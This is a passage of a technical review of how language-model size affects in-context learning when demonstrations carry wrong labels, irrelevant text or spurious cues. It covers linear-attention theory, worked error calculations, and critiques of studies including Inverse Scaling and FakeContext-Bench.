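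Small models can also repeat the label used in the demonstrations when it is clearly wrong for the new input. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) asked six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to label short descriptions of animals "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B, the largest, got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

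This is easier than learning a reversed rule, because the model only has to repeat a word. It is also a fair reading of the prompt, since "always answer cat" fits every demonstration. Liu therefore also used a mixture of five nonsense words as labels, which fit no such rule. The four models tested this way put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". They treated the demonstrated words as the only possible answers. So small models do use the labels in a prompt, but they have difficulty with reversed labels because they must attach each familiar word to the wrong kind of input.

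### A test with images, up to 235 billion parameters

These models are small, so it is unclear whether size still matters in current systems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested a much wider range of sizes, though with pictures instead of reversed labels. When a model has to count the legs of a peacock pictured with three, it often answers "two", because peacocks have two. The researchers showed the models other animals with the correct counts, some typical and some altered, to show that the answer should come from the picture. They set up similar conflicts with colours, road signs, and the direction and position of objects.

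Sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 27.2 percentage points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on typical pictures barely changed, which suggests that the demonstrations did more than teach the answer format. The gains at 4 and 8 billion parameters were smaller and less concentrated on the altered pictures. Shuffling the labels also made little difference to these small models, so they apparently made little use of the demonstrations' content.

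The trend was not uniform. In the counting task, the gain fell from 32.6 points at 32 billion parameters to 29.4 at 235 billion. Gains also varied widely between models of similar size from different families. On typical and altered pictures together, Qwen3.5 27B gained 30.3 points and Qwen3-VL 32B only 9.7, partly because Qwen3-VL started from a much higher score.

The demonstrations in this experiment contradicted the models' priors about what a picture would show, but not the meaning of any word. The picture always supported the right answer, so a model only had to use an ability it already had. Wang and colleagues found that demonstrations helped less when the animals had four or five legs, and did not reliably improve the counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where there was no prior to overcome. Part of the larger models' advantage may therefore be that they process images more accurately,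 which gives them a more reliable answer to switch to once the demonstrations direct them to the picture.

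## Why might size make a model more sensitive to noise in the examples?

A model that learns more from the labels in a prompt may also lose more accuracy when some of those labels are wrong. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Zhenmei Shi, Junyi Wei and colleagues argue that this affects larger models most because they use more features of the input, including unimportant ones, and each extra feature lets more noise into the answer. They proved this for two simplified kinds of model. Tests on real language models support it only partly, and the larger model does better in several of them.

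### A model that estimates weights

In the first setting, an input is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a random error:

$$y = \langle w, x\rangle + \epsilon.$$

The weights $w$ define the task and differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the $M$ demonstrations. The error $\epsilon$ represents label noise with variance $\sigma^2$. This noise is present only at test time, not in training.

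A direction is a particular combination of the $d$ numbers, and the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. One can choose $d$ directions along which the inputs vary independently, with variances $\lambda_1 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$. Shi and colleagues treat these directions as hidden features. They compare the high-variance ones to informative words such as "positive" and "negative", and the low-variance ones to words such as "even" and "just". This comparison is only an intuition, since the mathematics does not imply that high-variance features are more relevant to what a user wants.

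The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention in transformers. It multiplies each demonstration's input by its label, averages the results, and uses the average to predict the label of the new input $x_q$:

$$\hat{y} = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big)^{\top} U x_q.$$

Training sets the matrix $U$, which then stays fixed. Shi and colleagues treat its rank $r$, the number of independent directions it can use, as the size of the model.

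The best matrix of rank $r$ provably keeps the $r$ directions with the highest variance and drops the rest. The training tasks give every direction the same weight on average, so the directions that vary most account for most of the variation in the labels. A model with limited capacity therefore loses least by dropping the others. The matrix treats the directions it keeps the same way at every rank, so a larger model does everything a smaller one does and also uses additional features.

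### Missed signal and added noise

Let $s$ be the part of $w$ that lies along the retained directions, and $\xi$ the part that the model misses. Shi and colleagues measure both with a variance-weighted norm:

$$\|s\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i s_i^2.$$

This is the variance in the labels that comes from the features the model covers, leaving noise aside. The same formula applied to $\xi$ gives the variance from the features it misses, and the two add up to the variance of the clean labels. The expected squared error on a new input is then approximately

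$$\|\xi\|^2 + \frac{1}{M}\Big[(r+1)\|s\|^2 + r\|\xi\|^2 + r\sigma^2\Big].$$

The approximation holds if $N\lambda_r$ is much larger than the sum of all the variances, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt. This means the training prompts must be long enough for the model to estimate even its weakest retained direction well.

The first term is the error from missed features, and adding demonstrations does not reduce it. The term in brackets is estimation error. The model estimates one weight per retained direction from the same $M$ demonstrations, and label noise and chance patterns in the inputs add some error to each estimate. The total estimation error grows with $r$ and shrinks as $M$ increases.

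Suppose the clean labels have a variance of 1. A rank-4 model covers 0.4 of that variance, a rank-12 model covers all of it, and the prompt has 16 demonstrations. The smaller model's error is

$$0.6 + \frac{1}{16}\big[5(0.4) + 4(0.6) + 4\sigma^2\big] = 0.875 + 0.25\sigma^2.$$

The table gives the errors of both models, with 16 demonstrations and with 160.

| Demonstrations | Error at rank 4 | Error at rank 12 | Noise variance above which rank 4 does better |
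|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.875 + 0.25σ² | 0.8125 + 0.75σ² | 0.125 |
| 160 | 0.6275 + 0.025σ² | 0.08125 + 0.075σ² | about 10.9 |

With 16 demonstrations, the smaller model performs better once the noise variance exceeds an eighth of the clean labels' variance. With 160, the noise variance would have to be almost 11 times that of the clean labels, so more demonstrations largely remove the larger model's disadvantage.

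Neither model does well with 16 demonstrations. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, and the larger model does worse than that once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25, as does the smaller model once it exceeds 0.5.

The comparison is less favourable to the larger model if the task depends only on features that the smaller one already covers. The additional directions then contribute nothing useful, and the larger model's error is higher by about

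$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\big(\|s\|^2 + \sigma^2\big),$$

where $r'$ is its rank. For ranks 4 and 12 and 16 demonstrations, the difference is $0.5 + 0.5\sigma^2$, so the larger model does worse even when every label is correct. In a small sample, irrelevant features correlate with the labels by chance, and the larger model uses those correlations.

### How training affects the disadvantage

The models in the worked example trained on very long prompts with exact labels, so they rely fully on their estimates even when they have only a few noisy examples. Training on prompts of a more realistic length would make them rely less on such estimates.

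Suppose the inputs have only 12 directions, with nearly equal variances, and both models trained on prompts of 16 demonstrations. The exact formula in the paper shrinks every estimated weight to about 55% of its previous value. The errors fall to about $0.76 + 0.08\sigma^2$ for the rank-4 model and $0.45 + 0.23\sigma^2$ for the rank-12 model. The smaller model now does better only when the noise variance exceeds about 2.1, compared with 0.125 before. Most of the larger model's disadvantage in the original example therefore came from training on long prompts and testing on a short one.

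Noise in the training prompts has a similar effect. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) analyses linear attention with noise as part of the training problem. The best model of limited rank again keeps the strongest directions, but it also shrinks them by an amount that depends on the noise. If the weight along some direction has variance $\lambda$ and the noise in its estimate has variance $\tau^2$, the best scaling factor is $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau^2)$, and the remaining error is

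$$\frac{\lambda\tau^2}{\lambda+\tau^2}.$$

Ignoring the direction would leave an error of $\lambda$, which is always larger. So in this setting, a larger model trained with the right amount of noise never does worse on average than a smaller one. Extra features cause harm only if the model gives them too much weight.

Shi and colleagues instead expect a robustness gap only if both the pretraining text and the prompt contain noise. They use "pretraining noise" to mean irrelevant or harmful patterns in the training text, which a larger model has the capacity to learn. Without such patterns, they expect the larger model to be as robust as the smaller one.

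### Pairs of features

The second setting tests whether the idea holds in a more complex model. An input now has $d$ hidden features, each present or absent, and the label indicates whether two particular features match. This pair changes from task to task, but most training tasks draw it from a set of $k$ important features. The model has two layers, and its size is its number of attention heads, which process the prompt in parallel.

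The best model with few attention heads covers only pairs of important features, while the best model with more heads also covers the rest. If $k = 2^{\nu_1}$ of the $d = 2^{\nu_2}$ features are important, covering only the important pairs requires $2(\nu_1+1)$ heads, and covering the rest as well requires $2(\nu_2+1)$. This result requires the less important tasks to be rare. With eight features and moderately informative examples (a correlation parameter of 0.1), they must make up less than about 1.5% of training.

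When the task uses important features, both models read the useful signal correctly. They differ in how much irrelevant variation in the demonstrations affects their output. The ratio of the smaller model's noise to the larger one's, measured by expected squared size, is

$$\frac{\nu_1+1}{\nu_2+1}.$$

With two important features out of eight, the smaller model has four heads and the larger has eight, a ratio of one half. With 32 important features out of 1,024, the ratio is 6/11, so the larger model covers 32 times as many features but admits less than twice as much noise. Covering more features therefore adds much less noise here than in the regression setting, where noise grows in proportion to the number of features covered. The demonstrations in this theorem have correct labels, and the noise comes from chance variation in features unrelated to the task, so the result provides little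 direct evidence about wrong labels.

### Flipped labels in Llama models

To compare the theory with real language models, Shi and colleagues repeated the flipped-label experiment of Wei and colleagues on Llama models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used five two-class language tasks, put 16 demonstrations in each prompt, and flipped an increasing share of the labels. Each score came from 1,000 test prompts per dataset and five runs.

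The larger models were more accurate when the labels were correct, but they lost more accuracy than the smaller models as the share of reversed labels rose. The smaller models' scores stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below chance. This pattern appeared in chat models and was at least as strong in base models.

Shi and colleagues interpret a larger share of reversed labels as a larger $\sigma^2$. This interpretation works only until half the labels are reversed. If the two labels are +1 and −1 and a random share $p$ of them is reversed, an input with true label $y$ gets a label with mean $(1-2p)y$ and variance $4p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$.

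| Share of labels reversed | Average label, as a multiple of the true one | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

When fewer than half of the example labels are flipped, most still support the original rule, so a drop in accuracy is a sign of sensitivity to noise. Past 50%, falling accuracy increasingly reflects the model learning the flipped rule, which is how Wei and colleagues interpreted it. The drop past 50% is therefore the weakest evidence that larger models are more sensitive to noise, even though it is the most dramatic part of the curve.

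The drop below 50% is also hard to compare between sizes. A small model that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose, and its score may stay flat because it never used the demonstrations much. It may also fall back on the ordinary meanings of words like "positive". The regression setting has no equivalent of such meanings, because the weights average zero across tasks and a model without demonstrations can only predict 0. That part of Shi and colleagues' theory therefore leaves out prior knowledge, which they use to interpret the Llama results.

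In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence from a set of maths problems to film-review sentences, then measured attention between the label and each sentence in the final layer. Over 100 prompts, Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while Llama 2 70B attended to both. This fits the idea that larger models take in more features. But the comparison involves only two models and one layer, and it doesn't show that the additional attention changed any answers, since a model may need to process a sentence to determine that it is irrelevant.

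### Theories that favour larger models

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, reach the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. They also study linear attention, and measure size by the dimension $m$ of each attention head. This is the same quantity that limits the rank in the regression setting of Shi and colleagues. But they disturb the task itself instead of the labels, by moving the distribution from which the weights come a distance $\rho$ away from its usual position. They derive an upper bound on the worst error such a shift can cause:

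$$\text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + \text{small terms},$$

where $N$ is now the number of demonstrations in the prompt. The shift that a model can tolerate grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so heads four times as large would tolerate twice the shift.

The two results rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other mathematically. Zhang and colleagues assume that the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard method that estimates all the weights and pulls them towards zero. A model of any size then covers every feature, which removes the trade-off that Shi and colleagues describe. The lemma that bounds how strongly predictions respond to changes in the task doesn't contain $m$. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity scales in models with several heads. Zhang and colleagues checked their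 derivation with the proof assistant Lean, but the benefit of size depends on whether the scaling assumption is true of real models.

Head dimension is also a poor measure of size in practice. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all have heads of dimension 128, so neither theory can explain differences between them unless it also includes depth or the number of heads.

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures model size by depth and studies how true statements can push a model towards a wrong answer. GPT-2 normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but it answers "basketball" after enough repetitions of a sentence saying that he is not good at basketball. This took two repetitions in the 12-layer model, eight in the 24-layer model and 11 in the 36-layer model.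 These models also differ in width and total size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

In their theory, each layer of a linear transformer performs one step of gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate through repeated small corrections. The estimate starts from what the model learned in training, and the prompt then moves it. With more layers, the best step size is smaller, and misleading examples do less damage. The upper limit on the error falls as the following quantity rises:

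$$\Big(1 - \frac{a}{L}\Big)^{L}, \qquad a \propto \frac{Nd}{n}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of misleading examples, $d$ the dimension of the inputs and $n$ the number of examples in each training prompt.

This benefit levels off quickly. If $a$ is 0.5 and doesn't depend on depth, the quantity is 0.5 with one layer and never exceeds about 0.61 with more. Doubling the length of the training prompts halves $a$ and raises the one-layer value to 0.75. So, under this formula, training on longer prompts helps more than adding layers, which agrees with the effect of training length in the regression setting.

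### Tests with wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They reversed a share of the labels in the demonstrations and recorded the largest share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. The table gives the results for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models classifying texts as SAFE or UNSAFE.

| Parameters | Layers | Tolerated share, 4 demonstrations | Tolerated share, 8 demonstrations | Accuracy with 8 correct labels |
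|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 97% |
| 3 billion | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 100% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 98% |

Tolerance rose with size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater depth of the 3-billion-parameter model. But the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models have the same depth and head dimension, and the 7-billion-parameter model tolerated more reversed labels with four demonstrations and fewer with eight. The figures are averages over three runs, and with four demonstrations one reversed label changes the share of reversed labels by 25 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Some reported values are above 0.5, although the paper gives 0.5 as the highest share tested.

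If a model still gives the original answers when more than half of the demonstration labels are reversed, it must be relying on something other than the demonstrations, such as the ordinary meanings of "SAFE" and "UNSAFE". Tolerating that much noise therefore wouldn't show that the model uses the demonstrations well.

The 70% threshold also favours models that start with high accuracy. Across all 21 models, the correlation between accuracy with correct labels and tolerance was 0.90. Consider a large model that falls from 95% to 75% and a small one that falls from 72% to 68%. The large model lost five times as many points, so it looks more sensitive by Shi and colleagues' measure, but it passes the threshold while the small one fails. Someone choosing a model for a task with a few labelling errors would usually care about the remaining accuracy, which is higher for the large model.

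Random labels provide a cleaner test than reversed ones. Pan and colleagues found a greater loss in larger models, which supports the claim that larger models depend more on correct labels but doesn't show that small models are unaffected by wrong ones. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, two models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters gained little from correct labels but lost a good deal of accuracy when every label was wrong.

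Fitting wrong labels doesn't always lead to wrong answers. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on artificial classification tasks and reversed 40% of the labels in the prompt. The models could reproduce the wrong labels and still classify new inputs perfectly. When the labels of the new inputs were also noisy during training, models could fail on higher-dimensional data. The experiment concerns the dimension of the data, not model size, but it weakens the assumption that a model that can memorise errors must also generalise from them.

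The damage also depends on which wrong labels appear. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) used tasks with several classes and replaced 30% of the labels. Random replacements lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, while replacements from the three classes most similar to the true one lowered it by 7.0. With the similar replacements, the demonstrations no longer gave a clear advantage over having none.

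Further tests suggest that the loss came largely from the evidence for a wrong answer, not just from the missing evidence for the right one. Giving examples a wrong label reduced performance by 13.1 points more than deleting them did. Assigning all the wrong labels to one rival class reduced it by 13.2 points more than spreading them over several. Independent errors, like those in the regression setting, tend to cancel out as their number grows, but errors that favour the same wrong answer don't. More demonstrations may therefore not help a large model as much as the worked example suggests.

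### Irrelevant text

*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes earlier work in which unnecessary sentences in maths problems significantly lowered accuracy, even in larger and more advanced models. This shows that irrelevant text can still distract larger models, but not that it affects them more than smaller ones. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that noise in the context easily misleads language models. One remedy it explores is further training on NoisyInstruct, a dataset whose distractors range from random text to hard negatives, which are easily mistaken for relevant material.

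Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how distraction changes with model size in two families of base models from 2023. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion. The prompts contained a factual statement to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is", preceded by a random word, an irrelevant fact or a false answer. They measured how much the added text changed the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities for the next word.

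The table compares the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models. The boost is the increase in the distracting word's score. The lead is how far the right answer's score exceeds the distracting word's once the text is present.

| Text before the question | Boost, 111 million | Boost, 13 billion | Lead, 111 million | Lead, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word ("Telescope.") | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |
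| Irrelevant fact ("Dolphins are mammals.") | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| False answer ("The capital of Germany is Munich.") | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |

The boost from a random word more than doubled as model size increased, while the boost from a false answer fell to about a quarter. The Pythia models showed the same trends, though less strongly. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant words.

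The second conclusion is true of the boost, but it gives a misleading picture of the answers. Without distracting text, the right answer's average lead over the random word was 6.27 in the smallest model and 10.42 in the largest. The random word reduced those leads to 5.54 and 8.24, so the reduction was about three times as large in the largest model. The remaining leads correspond to odds in favour of the right answer of about 250 to 1 in the smallest model and 3,800 to 1 in the largest. The largest model is therefore more sensitive to the irrelevant word but still less likely to choose it over the right answer.

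The result for false answers can be reconciled with the finding that larger models follow reversed labels more readily. Sixteen consistently reversed labels give a model a new rule to learn, while a single false sentence about Germany does not. Larger models may be less affected by an isolated error because they have learned the fact better, yet may still follow a pattern of contrary examples because they are better at learning patterns from a prompt.

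## Do larger models rely more on spurious cues in the examples?

Demonstrations can mislead a model even when all their labels are correct. If every positive review in a prompt ends with the same irrelevant sentence, a model that is good at learning patterns from a prompt may learn to rely on that spurious cue. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li et al., 2024) concludes that larger models are more prone to exploit such cues. Experiments on cues in demonstrations only partly support this conclusion. The effect of size is often uneven, and on some tasks the largest models are the least misled.

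### An irrelevant word or sentence

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled texts and added a cue to the end of every text that had one of the two labels. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." If the texts with the cue are positive reviews, for example, the cue predicts all four labels as well as sentiment does, so the demonstrations are underspecified. They then added the same cue to negative test reviews, where sentiment and the cue call for different answers. A model that relies on the cue will call these reviews positive.

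They tried this on two sets of film reviews, a set of product reviews and a set of social-media posts labelled offensive or not. The models were two versions of GPT-2 and four OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. (The paper gives the added word as "Water" in one place and "movie" in another, and "movie" is hardly unrelated to film reviews.)

Some drops were large. On one set of film reviews, the word cue cut GPT-2 large's accuracy from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below chance. Two controls suggest that the model learned from the demonstrations to link the cue to a label. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points when the cue appeared only in the test reviews, and usually by less than 5 when it appeared only in the demonstrations.

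A single demonstration was enough to create this link. In prompts with eight demonstrations, adding the cue to one of them lowered accuracy more than adding it to four. Accuracy also fell more when the cue always came at the end of the text than when its position varied. Rewriting the texts of one class in Shakespearean or biblical English, a less obvious cue than an insertion, also noticeably lowered accuracy. This is more worrying because real collections of text often differ in style.

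### Does the drop grow with model size?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on the cue. Their sharpest contrast is between the two GPT-2 models. On reviews, the word cue lowered GPT-2 base's score by 1.0 point on average and GPT-2 large's by 33.7 points.

But GPT-2 base scored only 50% to 52% without the cue, so it showed no sign of having learned anything from the demonstrations, and its small drop is poor evidence that it could resist a cue. Its score still had room to fall, because following the cue on every test input would have brought it to zero. With the sentence cue, its accuracy on product reviews did fall from 52.4% to 9.9%. Even that drop is hard to interpret, because a model that always gives the cued label scores about 50% on ordinary reviews and 0% on a test made up entirely of the other class, whether or not the cue affects its answers.

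The OPT models are more informative because all of them did well on ordinary inputs. The table shows averages over the four datasets, with accuracy in per cent and drops in percentage points.

| OPT model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, word cue | Accuracy left | Drop, sentence cue | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 75.3 | 29.6 | 54.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 77.3 | 30.9 | 51.9 |
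| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 77.4 | 29.5 | 57.3 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 71.1 | 32.9 | 57.1 |

The drop in accuracy with the word cue doubled from the second-largest model to the largest, but did not rise steadily before that. With the sentence cue, the drop barely changed with model size, and the largest model was still more accurate than the smallest when the cue was present.

The flat average hides differences between datasets. On product reviews, the drop from the sentence cue shrank from 58.6 points at 2.7 billion parameters to 34.6 at 13 billion. On the other three datasets, the average drop stayed around 22 or 23 points up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rose to 32.4. The OPT evidence that size increases reliance on cues therefore comes almost entirely from OPT-13B, and we would need results from other models above 10 billion parameters to tell whether it is typical.

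Differences between model families were larger than this. GPT-2 large has fewer than a billion parameters, yet on the three sets of reviews it lost 34 points with the word cue and 50 with the sentence cue, while OPT-13B lost 20 and 33.

Tang and colleagues also report that the effect grows with size in information extraction, but only their results for the two GPT-2 models mostly fit this claim. In OPT, the effect was generally smaller in the larger models. One task was to find the name of a film's director. The demonstrations had a marker such as "##" on both sides of the director's name, but the test sentence had it around an actor's name. Across two extraction tasks and two kinds of marker, OPT's performance dropped by an average of 9.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 8.5 at 2.7 billion, 4.4 at 6.7 billion and 5.5 at 13 billion.

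In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, a study of cues already present in the test text, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object that this experiment covered few models and only fairly simple cues. The objection is fair, but the inconsistent trend within OPT is a bigger problem for the claim about size.

### Text length and answer position

Differences in text length are more common in real prompts than planted sentences. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, the demonstrations were the eight longest texts of one class and the eight shortest of the other. The researchers sorted the test inputs by length. If a model had learned to link long texts with a label, it should do better on long texts of that class than on short ones.

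Models from five families, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, showed this pattern, and a difference in average length of about three words could be enough to produce it. The researchers also compared OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. The comparison did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, on which the word cue had the largest effect of any OPT model that Tang and colleagues tested.

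Length cues generally began to matter at about eight demonstrations and became stronger with more. But with the planted sentence, three of the four OPT models had their largest drop with two demonstrations. This may be because an odd sentence stands out immediately, while a difference in length becomes clear only after several examples.

The main results of the length study come from difficult sentence-pair tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences with many words in common mean the same thing. Models probably rely more on length when they can barely detect the intended feature. This may explain why the results differ from those of Si and colleagues, whose GPT-3 models followed sentiment rather than length on more than 98% of reviews.

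The position of the answer can also serve as a cue. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts a test from infant psychology in which babies keep looking for a toy under box A after watching someone move it to box B. Every demonstration in the prompt is a two-option question whose correct answer is A, so the rule "always answer A" fits them all, but the correct answer to the test question is B.

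With 25 demonstrations, the two larger models lost 8.7% of their accuracy on average and the two smaller ones lost 20.8%. Han and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found. But the two model families in the averages showed opposite trends. Llama 3 lost 41.5% at 8 billion parameters and 6.5% at 70 billion. Qwen1.5 had no average loss at 7 billion and lost 11.0% at 72 billion, mainly because its accuracy on maths questions fell from 50% to 28%.

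Llama 3 70B got only 28% of the maths questions right with ordinary demonstrations, when guessing between two options would give 50%. Something other than the cue must have caused some of its errors, so the experiment doesn't settle whether larger models rely more on spurious cues.

### Lucky bets and repeated answers

In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize invited people to submit tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. In two of them, the demonstrations are all correctly labeled but misleading as a whole.

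In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. In one demonstration, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the answer is that he made the wrong decision. In all ten demonstrations, people win when the expected value of the bet is positive and lose when it is negative. The answers therefore fit two rules, one based on the bet's expected value and the other on its outcome.

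These rules give different answers to the test question. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he wins. The bet was bad, with an expected loss of $46.70, but a model that relies on the outcome will classify it as good.

In Repetitive Algebra, the model sees ten simple equations with their answers, followed by a test question. The answer is 39 for the first nine equations, 35 for the tenth, and 39 again for the test question. The model chooses between 39 and 35. Repeating the previous answer would have worked for the second through ninth equations, but it gives 35 on the test question, which is wrong. The task is an imperfect test of algebra, since a model that copies the most common answer will also be right.

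On Hindsight Neglect, all the model families started near chance, and their accuracy fell below it once training compute reached about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. In McKenzie and colleagues' explanation, the smallest models guess because they can use neither rule, while somewhat larger ones are consistently wrong because they can use the outcome but not the expected value. Results on Repetitive Algebra were mixed. GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse with size, whereas most of the OPT and instruction-tuned GPT-3 models improved or recovered after an initial fall.

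Even the clear decline on Hindsight Neglect doesn't show how common such declines are, because the contest rewarded people for finding them.

### U-shaped results

If a medium-sized model fails because it has learned only the easier rule, a larger one might learn the intended rule and do better. Wei, Kim and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). They used the original prompts and two variations. One added a solved example of the task, and the other added the same example with its reasoning written out, so that the model would write its own reasoning before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

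| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect, original | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| with a solved example | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| with written reasoning | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra, original | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |
| with a solved example | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| with written reasoning | 1.8 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 64.5 |

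With the original prompt, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect falls from near chance to 20.0% as models get larger, then rises to 88.3%. The fall may not be due to size alone, because the smallest model trained on about a twentieth as much text as the others. The rise is better evidence of an effect of size, since the three larger models trained on the same amount. On Repetitive Algebra, accuracy rises with every increase in size, and the smallest model chooses the previous answer more often than any other model.

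Adding written reasoning to the example removed the dip on Hindsight Neglect. At 8 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 14.0% to 56.5%. This suggests that the model could sometimes work out the value of a bet but did not do so when it had to answer immediately. The comparison is imperfect because Wei and colleagues scored freely written answers in the reasoning test but compared the probabilities of two given answers in the others.

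A disambiguating example alone did not have the same effect. In another version of the test, the added example was chosen at random from the same dataset. Every question in that dataset describes a bet whose outcome conflicts with its expected value, so the example's label contradicted the outcome rule. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored only 21.3%, while the 62-billion-parameter model rose from 44.8% to 62.5%. As with GPT-3 and punctuation, a model could keep using a rule after seeing evidence against it.

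On Repetitive Algebra, the largest model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 64.5% when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning therefore does not reliably fix every misleading prompt, although part of this drop could come from the stricter scoring.

Wei and colleagues call their explanation for the U shape speculative. They suggest that medium-sized models perform an easier "distractor task", such as reading off the outcome of the bet, and that large models ignore it. They did not test whether models that do better on the distractor task by itself do worse on the real one.

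Results from later models support the recovery. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows accuracy on Hindsight Neglect falling across earlier models, then rising sharply with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues put GPT-4's accuracy at 100%. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method, so this jump can't be credited to size alone. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on both tasks and found mostly near-perfect accuracy, whether the models reasoned briefly or at length.

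Even a capable model cannot recover from some misleading demonstrations. Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades after seeing examples from a single group of students. Within each group, students who studied more had lower grades, but the groups differed in their overall levels. Predictions were typically off by 0.2 to 0.25 grade points on a ten-point scale for the same group and by 1.2 to 1.5 for a different group, and more reasoning did not help. The examples contained no information about the other group's level, whereas the bets in Hindsight Neglect come with the odds needed to judge them.

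### Demonstrations of a false rule

In September 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues introduced a harder test for current models, FakeContext-Bench, in *When Context Misleads*. It has 3,500 questions in seven subjects, including physics, history and computer science. Each prompt presents a false theory, gives demonstrations that follow it exactly, and then asks a question whose true answer differs from the one the theory implies.

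One prompt introduces a personal theory of mechanics. It states that the force on an object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. Three demonstrations apply this formula. The question concerns a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The two formulas give

$$F_{\text{theory}} = \frac{4 \times 18}{3} = 24 \text{ N}, \qquad F_{\text{real}} = \frac{4 \times (18-12)}{3} = 8 \text{ N}.$$

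If $N_R$ is the number of answers that match reality and $N_C$ the number that match the false rule, the main score is

$$\text{Reality Rate} = \frac{N_R}{N_R + N_C}.$$

It leaves out answers that match neither, so a model doesn't lose points for bad arithmetic. But models of different ability may be scored on different questions, because each model's failures are excluded.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 base models of different sizes and compared the Reality Rate with ICLEval, a test of ordinary in-context learning. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the ICLEval score rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. They describe this as inverse scaling, but the fall is small and again comes with the largest model. The Reality Rate was 27.66% at 4 billion parameters and 27.51% at 8 billion, almost the same as at 0.6 billion. These results are stronger evidence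 that better in-context learning doesn't protect models from spurious cues than that it makes them more vulnerable.

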